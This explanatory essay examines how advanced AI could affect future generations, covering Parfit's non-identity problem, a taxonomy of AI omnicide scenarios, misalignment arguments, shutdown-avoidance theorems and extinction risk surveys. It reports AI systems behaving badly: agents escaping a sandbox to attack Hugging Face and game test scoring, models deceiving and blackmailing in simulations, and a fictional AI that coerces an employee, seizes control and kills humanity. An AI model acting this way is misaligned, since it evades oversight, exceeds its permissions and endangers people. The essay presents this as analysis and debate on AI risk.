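# How advanced AI affects future generations, including the possibility that none follows

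## What AI could change for people not yet born

Future generations are people who do not exist yet and whose existence depends partly on what people do now. Parents affect them by deciding when to have a child, and governments affect them by building roads or starting wars. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could affect them too, perhaps more than roads or wars have. OpenAI and its rivals keep building more capable systems, and some researchers expect this work to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. How that would turn out depends a good deal on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. (A system that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes shows how far apart those two aims can be.)

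Choices about AI today can change whether anyone is born in the future, how many people are born, which people they are, and how well they live. A cure for a childhood cancer, found with AI in 2040, would mostly change how well some people live and for how long. If millions of adults come to prefer AI companions to dating, fewer children will be born, and many of them will have different parents from the children who would otherwise have been born. An AI system that killed everyone would leave no future generations. That outcome deserves separate treatment from a smaller population, which could grow again in later generations.

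Of the four questions, hardly anyone thinks unprompted about which people will live, and that question causes most of the philosophical problems.

### Same people, different people, different numbers

The usual way of sorting these choices comes from *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), an extract from the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. It compares pairs of options by the people who would ever live under each. In a Same People Choice, exactly the same people would live either way. In a Same Number Choice, different people would live but the total would be the same. In a Different Number Choice, the total would change as well.

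*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), Parfit's last essay, illustrates the distinction with three imaginary women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will die of a disease at forty instead of living to eighty. She will have the same child whatever she does, so she faces a Same People Choice. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the disease and die at forty, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. This is a Same Number Choice. Any child Sarah has will die at forty, and she must decide whether to have one at all, which is a Different Number Choice.

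Most people think Ruth would do wrong to refuse the treatment, because refusing would be much worse for her child. Most people also think Clare should wait, but the same reason doesn't apply to her. A child she conceived now would probably have a life well worth living, and waiting would not lengthen that child's life, because the longer life would belong to a different child.

Whether the people concerned have been born yet matters little here. In an earlier paper, *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagined a lazy technician who skips a check on a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands. Skipping one check probably doesn't change who is born in those two centuries, so the victims can say that the technician made their lives worse. Parfit then imagined a community that chooses a risky energy policy because it brings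 a somewhat higher standard of living, and a similar disaster follows two centuries later. These victims cannot say that the choice made their lives worse, because a policy on that scale changes who is born.

### AI in 2028 or AI in 2058

Suppose a society could build superintelligence in 2028 or delay it until 2058, and people survive in either case. On the early path, an accountant loses her job in 2029, retrains in another city and marries a man she meets there. On the late path, she keeps her job and marries a colleague. Her children have different fathers on the two paths, so they are different children. Her neighbours marry each other on both paths, but on the early path they work shorter hours and conceive their first child in March instead of May, which is enough to make it a different child too.

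Advanced AI could change which people are born, because each person grows from one egg and one sperm cell out of millions. Parfit claimed only that a child conceived more than a month earlier or later would have been a different person, which he thought any plausible theory of identity could accept. He added that a difference of even a few seconds would almost certainly bring a different sperm cell to the egg, so small disturbances to daily life can change who is born. The British miners' strike of 1974 caused television to close down an hour early, and Parfit remarked that this must have shifted the timing of thousands of conceptions. Superintelligence would presumably disrupt people's routines more than the early shutdown did.

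The effect also compounds over generations. Let *s* be the share of one generation who would have been born on both paths. A child belongs to both paths only if both parents do and the same egg and sperm meet. If people pair off at random, the share in the next generation is *q* × *s*², where *q* is the chance that two such parents conceive the same child on both paths. If *q* is one half, which is far too high given the point about seconds, the share falls from 100% among people alive in 2028 to 50% in the next generation, then 12.5%, 0.8% and 0.003%. By the fifth generation it is about one person in two billion. The value of *q* is invented, but at thirty years to a generation the result agrees with Parfit's guess that after one or two centuries the two populations would have nobody in common. He asked doubters to consider how many people now alive would have been born if nobody had invented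 railways and motor cars.

If the builders of 2028 hurried, people in 2200 might live under constant surveillance by systems that nobody can switch off. Their lives would be worth living, but worse than the lives people would have had in 2200 on the late path. Yet none of them would have been born if the builders had waited. This is the non-identity problem: a choice that changes who is born seems to harm none of the people who are born. The problem doesn't favor haste over delay. If the late path turned out worse, its people could not complain about the thirty years of delay either, since they would owe their existence to it.

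The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes the problem as a conflict between three beliefs. The first is that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. The second is that giving someone a life that is flawed but worth living does not make things worse for that person, if the only alternative was never to exist. The third is that some acts of this kind are still wrong. Most philosophers who have worked on the problem think at least one of these beliefs must be rejected, and they most often reject the first.

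Philosophers disagree about how much it matters morally that a bad policy is worse for nobody in particular. On Parfit's No Difference View, the objection to the policy is just as strong as if it were worse for particular people. On what Parfit called a Two-Tier View, the objection is weaker but remains. David Boonin accepts that such choices can make the world go much worse but denies that they are wrong.

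### Two ways of counting

These disagreements reflect two broad views. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists, or who will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, good lives add value to the world even if nobody would have missed them. The person-affecting view is appealing because it is hard to see how anything could be bad without being bad for someone. The impersonal view easily explains why Clare should wait.

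Parfit devised a test of whether someone leans towards a person-affecting view. A health service can afford one of two programmes. One tests pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child, and treats it. The other tests women before they conceive for a different condition, which would also disable the child but always passes within two months, and advises those who have it to wait. Each programme would mean a thousand fewer disabled children a year. Without the tests in pregnancy, a thousand children a year would be disabled who could have been healthy. Without the tests before conception, just as many would be disabled, but none of them would otherwise have existed, because their parents would have waited and had other children. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, but reported that some people he knew did not share this intuition. Someone with a strict person-affecting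 view would fund the tests in pregnancy.

The same split matters a great deal for AI. The arithmetic above suggests that almost everyone alive in 2200 would not have existed if we had made different choices about AI this decade. On a person-affecting view, the choice between 2028 and 2058 should therefore be judged by how it affects people alive now and a few born very soon, such as whether the technology kills them or cures them in time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly takes this standpoint in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), whose subtitle limits it to "existing people". On an impersonal view, the people of 2200 also count, whoever they turn out to be, and it matters how many of them there are.

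Some positions fall in between. In 1984 Parfit proposed that, if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. This principle settles Clare's case but leaves open whether more people would be better than fewer. By 2017 he preferred what he called a wide person-affecting principle and thought it had been a mistake to rely on impersonal ones. The person-affecting view defined above is the narrow kind, which he rejected throughout.

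### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of the last human being, whatever the cause. It need not involve violence. In the example that opens Parfit's last essay, people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the longer life, and humanity ends when the last of them dies.

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by causing extinction or by leaving survivors in a permanently bad condition. For example, a government could use AI to watch and police its subjects so thoroughly that no later generation could remove it. This would be an existential catastrophe even if many children were still born. A plague that killed half the world would not be one if the survivors rebuilt and went on to do what humanity might have done without the plague.

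Whether extinction can occur without existential catastrophe depends on who counts as humanity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli finds that writers on the subject seldom address this question in detail. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage gradually turns our descendants into a new species, which still speaks some of our languages and appreciates most of our culture. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, yet it would be odd to mourn. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, whom Sauchelli quotes, sees no cause for concern in such a change by itself.

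AI complicates the relationship between human extinction and existential catastrophe. Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk concerns the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent ruin of its prospects, and AI systems might qualify as such life. The philosopher Toby Ord would include under "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that people create. Under definitions this broad, the death of every human might not count as an existential catastrophe if the right sort of machines survived. Many people would distrust the definitions for that reason. In any case, this possibility is a reason to distinguish the two terms and say which one is meant.

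### AI in late 2026

AI already helps build its own successors. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that AI agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though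 people remained central to the work. Forecasters draw very different conclusions from such numbers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can handle in real work are far shorter than the well-known forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

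Parfit's energy policies were hypothetical, but real people are now making choices about AI. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published a statement by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far enough beyond their understanding. Altman and Brockman also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The statement doesn't bind other companies, and OpenAI is still building AI. But whether companies adopt such limits, and how soon, will affect who is born and what kind of world they are born into.

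AI could affect future generations in five main ways. It could cause human extinction. AI systems could replace humanity, which some people would welcome. People could have fewer children and live much longer, which would change how many people are born and how much room older generations leave them. Those who hold power when advanced AI arrives could entrench institutions or values so firmly that later people would be very unlikely to change them, an outcome known as lock-in. Even if none of this happens, AI could change later people's daily lives, including how they learn, work and raise children.

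## How AI could leave no human descendants

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) use a decision tree and five short stories to describe how AI could cause omnicide, which they define as the killing of all or almost all humans. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates, and apologise in case that is a mistake.

### Five ways to kill nearly everyone

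The tree first divides omnicides by whether anyone meant to kill. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. If someone did, it is classified by whether the killer was a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. An event that fits more than one category goes into the earliest. An omnicide can be intentional even if the killer did not mean to kill everyone. For example, if a government sets out to destroy an enemy's army and the war kills nearly everyone on Earth, that is intentional omnicide by a state.

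In the unintentional story, robots become ordinary household helpers, some countries grant them legal rights, and from 2030 they take over nearly all the work and most of the buying. Farmland then earns more under solar panels than under crops. People have too little money to outbid the machines and too few votes to change the rules, and most starve. This is an extreme case of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over the work that made institutions depend on people.

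The story about states ends in a world war. Robots make countries self-sufficient, so the countries have less trade to lose by fighting. Each guards its borders with drones, tens of millions in all, and leaders show toughness by programming them to attack whenever a rival crosses some line. One crossing sets off a counterattack, which crosses another line, and a leader who tries to stop the fighting looks weak at home. The war spreads until it has killed almost all humans.

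In the story about institutions, robotics companies have grown strong enough to defend themselves. One of them destroys foreign spy drones and strikes back abroad without permission. Its own government attacks it, and similar conflicts break out in other countries. A company that fears defeat releases a lethal pathogen, keeps the vaccine for its staff and tries to bargain with it, but fails. Most people die within months.

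In the story about individuals, people commit atrocities in realistic simulated worlds for entertainment and compete for places on leaderboards. Over time, some come to want to commit real atrocities. Some want to punish humanity for past genocides, and others want to end what they see as endless unhappiness. Several groups rehearse a worldwide attack in simulation until they have removed its weak points, then carry it out, killing most or all humans.

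Finally, the AI system itself may intend to kill. In one such story, a system that produces social media posts has learned to imitate people and picked up something like a wish to survive. People could switch it off, so it bribes and frightens an employee of another company into copying a more capable system for it. The two systems seize control of the internet and many of the world's robots, and they win a war with the help of people who side with them. The survivors live pleasantly under AI rule until robots can run the economy without them. Then the systems break down living things, including people, for fuel and building material.

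The ten-step story is less likely than any one of its steps, and some of its dates look early, such as humanoid robots being commonplace from 2027. The tree is harder to fault because its branches cover both possibilities, that someone meant to kill or that nobody did. But it doesn't show how likely each branch is.

### The last survivors

Only the story about the murderous AI systems clearly ends in extinction. In the story about companies, the vaccinated staff presumably survive. The drone war kills almost all humans, and the spread of solar panels starves most people. Whether everyone dies or almost everyone does matters enormously for future generations, because a few thousand survivors could have descendants.

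An event that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million alive, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave 8,000. If those 8,000 found one another and their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 1,400 years.

Killing the last few thousand people is much harder than killing the first few billion, because methods that kill most people tend to work less well on the rest. A pathogen that spreads from person to person reaches fewer new hosts as people die or hide, and some people may be naturally resistant. Attackers aim bombs and drones at places where people are concentrated. Submarine crews, researchers in Antarctica and islanders who rarely meet outsiders would escape many disasters that killed everyone in the cities. Small groups might still die out later if they could not grow enough food or their children could not find partners. But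 that would take years, and one surviving group would be enough to prevent extinction.

Killing the last survivors of a catastrophe would require hunting them for a long time or making the whole planet uninhabitable. A superintelligent system with its own factories might be able to do either. It could search with drones for decades, or keep building until its industry had poisoned the air and covered the farmland. But it would need the factories first. A system that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, since people still run the power stations and repair the grid.

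### The argument from misaligned superintelligence

The best-known case for expecting such a system is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

1. *Capability.* AI companies are on course to build systems that far exceed people at science, planning and persuasion.
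2. *Unintended goals.* Developers grow these systems through training instead of writing them line by line, and training will leave them with goals that nobody chose.
3. *Power.* Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a superintelligent system will try to gain them at people's expense.
4. *Failure to correct.* People will not be able to repair the system's goals in time, and they would lose a fight with it. They don't get a second try.

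*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that is much more cautious than Yudkowsky and Soares's title. It has six premises, to which Carlsmith assigned probabilities in 2021, each assuming that the earlier ones hold: by 2070, it will be possible to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals (65%); there will be strong incentives to do so (80%); aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%); some misaligned systems will seek power over people (65%); this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity (40%); and that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, though a year later Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone can therefore find every premise fairly plausible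 and still think the conclusion unlikely.

Evidence for the capability premise has grown quickly and includes METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

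In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers' combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey. A year earlier, the date had been 2047. For automating every occupation, however, the date was 2098. The two questions sound nearly alike but produced dates 56 years apart, so neither date deserves much trust.

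#### Would training produce dangerous goals?

Researchers have many small examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. They rewarded one simulated agent for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. This is reward misspecification, where the reward differs from what the designers wanted. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. This is goal misgeneralisation, where behaviour that served the designers' purpose in training stops doing so in a new setting.

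Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a little misalignment is harmless. An AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would not kill anyone. The argument requires a system that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or one that values some other goal so strongly that nothing else counts. Thorstad argues that language models understand morality too well for that. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model declined and gave sensible moral reasons.

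An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system will do when cheating would earn it a better score. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had authorised this, and OpenAI's researchers did not know it was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scored and get around it. Other developers later disclosed similar incidents.

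Models like these could presumably have explained why breaking into another company is wrong, yet they did it anyway, which weakens Thorstad's reassurance. But the agents were trying to get a better test score, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they wanted to rule anyone. Cheating on a test is very far from accepting human extinction. Anthropic's experiments are similarly limited, because its researchers saw models deceive and blackmail people in simulations built to provoke such behaviour. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express.

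#### Would the system seek power?

Nick Bostrom gave the standard version of the power premise, which is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. For example, a system that proves theorems needs computers and one that makes cars needs steel, and neither can continue its work if someone switches it off.

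Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that an agent will therefore seek it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument also works only if a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

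The bank example only works for someone who cares about other people. Only the police would deter a robber who didn't care about the bank's customers, and a superintelligent system might have no police to fear. So the objection to the power premise is only as strong as the objection to the premise about unintended goals. The argument also doesn't require most systems to be dangerous, since one could be enough if it were much more capable than the others.

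Some researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that moves between states, collects a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. They proved that a state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

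A small example shows why this favours avoiding shutdown. Suppose a very patient agent can switch itself off or enter a room with two places, and can stay forever wherever it ends up. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Being off gets the 3 in only two of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 places in the room, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the assignments.

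Thorstad raises three objections. First, avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, since an agent might keep its options open in order to save the whales. Second, the counting argument can easily be made to give the opposite result. Replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a thousand harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave, puts the best outcome in Dreamland in 1,000 of every 1,002 arrangements. The same reasoning then implies that agents will choose to enter Dreamland, so either the danger is easy to remove or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. Third, real agents don't get their values at random. A kind person's values, for example, aren't a matter of luck, even though most ways of rearranging them would make her cruel.

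These objections seem right about the theorems, but they do not refute the larger argument. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training produces goals that resemble the intended ones in familiar situations and differ badly when the system gains new powers, not that training picks goals at random. Whether they are right depends on how training works, so theorems about shuffled rewards cannot settle the question.

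An AI system that ruled the world might also leave people alone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the usual arguments for why it might not. Bostrom points out that human bodies contain useful resources and that people depend on many more. Yudkowsky says that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. One reply is that eight billion people use only a tiny part of the resources a superintelligent system could reach, especially if it could leave the Earth, so even slight concern for them might be enough to spare them. That makes extinction less certain than loss of control, but it offers little reassurance because nobody knows how to guarantee even slight concern.

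#### Could people correct it?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, disagree sharply about the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions, then compared the two men's arguments. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people can recover from failures.

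LeCun expects defences to develop alongside attacks, as they have with earlier technologies. He thinks everyone would have an AI assistant at least as smart as any system trying to manipulate them, and that the assistant would block manipulation much as a filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it bug-free for a century or more while the system changes itself. A failure could cause human extinction, leaving no chance to recover as a company can after an ordinary security failure.

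The events of July offer some support to both LeCun and Hubinger. The agents had passed tens of thousands of messages before anyone stopped them, which suggests that people are already struggling to monitor such systems. But people did find out, investigators reconstructed what had happened, and the damage was limited. LeCun's position would be stronger if there were a reason to expect that the next failure, with a more capable system, would also leave time for repairs. Hubinger wrote in September that researchers do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one.

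### Estimates of the probability

In the most widely quoted question from its surveys, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The question gives no time span, and it combines two outcomes that are very different for future generations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes disempowerment without extinction as a state in which people might remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. They could still have children. Because the question combines the two outcomes, nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability belongs to extinction.

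The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%, so a slightly different sample could have produced a lower median. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of the researchers' 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

About one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, as Portfolio notes. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey, objecting that many questions took the point of view of people who already believe in existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers,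 who could name any concern, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. These results are compatible with researchers putting the chance of extinction at 5%, since they may still worry more about something else, such as deepfakes.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on short-term questions) put it at 0.38%. The tournament counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, which is a slightly easier threshold to meet than the death of every human. In the spring of 2026, the same institute asked about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr. A 10% loss would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave more than seven billion people alive.

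Many individual estimates became public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Hubinger backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects higher figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving's figure comes from filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. SMARTmania points out that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and mostly heard from those with something to say. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) includes older figures from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also reports that Lila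 Ibrahim of Google DeepMind would say only that the risk is not zero, because any number would be a guess.

| Who | Outcome | Time span | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5% | Kauk |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10% | Portfolio |
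| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% | Financial Express |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None | About 50% | Klainerman |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70%, as reported | Klainerman |
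| Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, 2026 | Extinction | None | At least 10% | SMARTmania |
| Hinton, reported in 2026 | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | Basir |
| Amodei, reported in 2026 | Extremely bad outcomes | None | About 25% | Basir |

Reports often drop these distinctions when they repeat the estimates. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes researchers as predicting extinction "this decade", but Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", a period that ends several years later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4% as researchers' mean estimate of extinction within 100 years, but the question also included disempowerment. The same work lists estimates of "doom" from under 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (Yampolskiy), and warns that people mean different things by the word. It lists Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment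 researcher, at 46% and Hinton at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts Hinton at 50%. Christiano's warning in September 2026, reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, was of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and was not specifically about extinction.

Estimates depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the talks, on a question close to the one AI Impacts used. People who attend such events are presumably more worried than most. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, with far less spread than among researchers. The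 models' answers are not independent support for the survey results, because the models were trained on text that includes the surveys.

None of these figures comes from counting past cases, since there are none. They show that many people who know the technology well think extinction is far too likely to ignore, but not whether the true probability is closer to 1% or 30%.

### Protection from other dangers

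AI might also prevent human extinction from other causes. It could help design a vaccine within days of an outbreak, or detect a new pathogen in a city's sewage before doctors saw any patients. It might help inspectors check that countries were keeping to a nuclear treaty. A fair estimate of AI's effect on the chance of extinction has to take the risk it adds and subtract the risk it removes.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) roughly estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years at one in ten from unaligned AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. These figures include catastrophes other than extinction. By these estimates, an AI that eliminated both of the other risks would remove about 3.4 percentage points of risk this century while adding about ten.

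Over a longer period the comparison can reverse. If the extinction risk from pandemics and nuclear war stayed at 3.4% per century, humanity would have only about a 50% chance of lasting 2,000 years without advanced AI. If advanced AI carried a one-time extinction risk of 10% and then permanently removed the other dangers, the chance would be 90%. But if ordinary progress in medicine and diplomacy halved the other risks each century, the chance without advanced AI would be about 93%, and building it would make survival slightly less likely.

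The case for AI as a protector depends mostly on whether people could deal with the other dangers alone or with AI much weaker than superintelligence. Designing vaccines, for example, does not obviously require a system that could take over the world. The same skill in biology can also help someone start a pandemic. AI has already helped scientists design new viruses, according to the Los Angeles Times.

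## Whether the absence of future people is a loss

If an AI system killed everyone, about eight billion people would die and nobody would be born after them. Almost everyone agrees that the deaths would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about whether it would also be bad that nobody came afterwards. On some views, extinction is only slightly worse than a catastrophe with a few million survivors, and on others it is thousands of times worse.

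### Two cases from Parfit

In the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best outcome and the war without survivors the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99% war or between the 99% war and the 100% war. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater", according to a 2021 review of Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books.

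Judged by deaths alone, the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people is 99 times as big as the step from 99% to 100%, which would add 80 million deaths. Parfit's answer that the second step is the greater loss makes sense only if it matters enormously that the survivors could have had descendants. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* points out that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and too young, and the main difference is that other people will survive them.

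A war that killed everyone would combine mass killing with the end of human history. In his last essay, Parfit imagines a case without the killing, in which everyone chooses to live for a thousand years and can therefore have no children. People get the long lives they wanted, so if the outcome is bad, it must be because nobody comes after them. Parfit thought it would probably be very much worse than if humanity continued, because of what later people could achieve over millions or billions of years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy.

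### How people answer

Parfit seems to have been right about what most people think. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, presented a version of his three outcomes to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable. Most participants ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last, and those who did then said which difference was greater.

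The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. The basic version described only the death tolls. In another, the victims were zebras, whose extinction would hardly affect people. In a third, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A fourth reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but not from extinction. The last said that, if anyone survived, humanity would eventually have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

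| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, with a wonderful future for survivors' descendants | 77% | 67% |

Oxford students answered much like the British public. In the basic version, 37% chose extinction as the bigger step, rising to 77% when the future was described as wonderful. Among people who named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of 28 chose extinction in the basic version. Schubert and colleagues recruited this group through an effective altruism newsletter and similar channels, so its members had probably heard the argument before.

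Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the future that would have followed. The reminder's effect supports this, though it also hinted at the answer the researchers had in mind. Half of the British participants who read the reminder still thought the first 80% of deaths made the bigger difference. Some may have considered the long term and decided it mattered less.

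The version about sterility comes closest to Parfit's thousand-year lives, because nobody dies early. Its effect was clear in Britain but not statistically significant in the United States. It doesn't isolate the absence of future people either, since sterilising 80% of people would harm billions who wanted children.

More recent surveys suggest that people care about several things at once. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). Across the samples, 66–70% of participants thought extinction within a century would be bad, 21–27% thought it neither good nor bad, and 7–9% thought it good. The reasons the American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Philosophers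 have built a separate theory on each of these reasons.

### Lives that never begin

The total view is the simplest theory that implies Parfit's verdict. On this view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, counting everyone who ever lives. An empty future is bad because it contains none of the happiness that people could have had.

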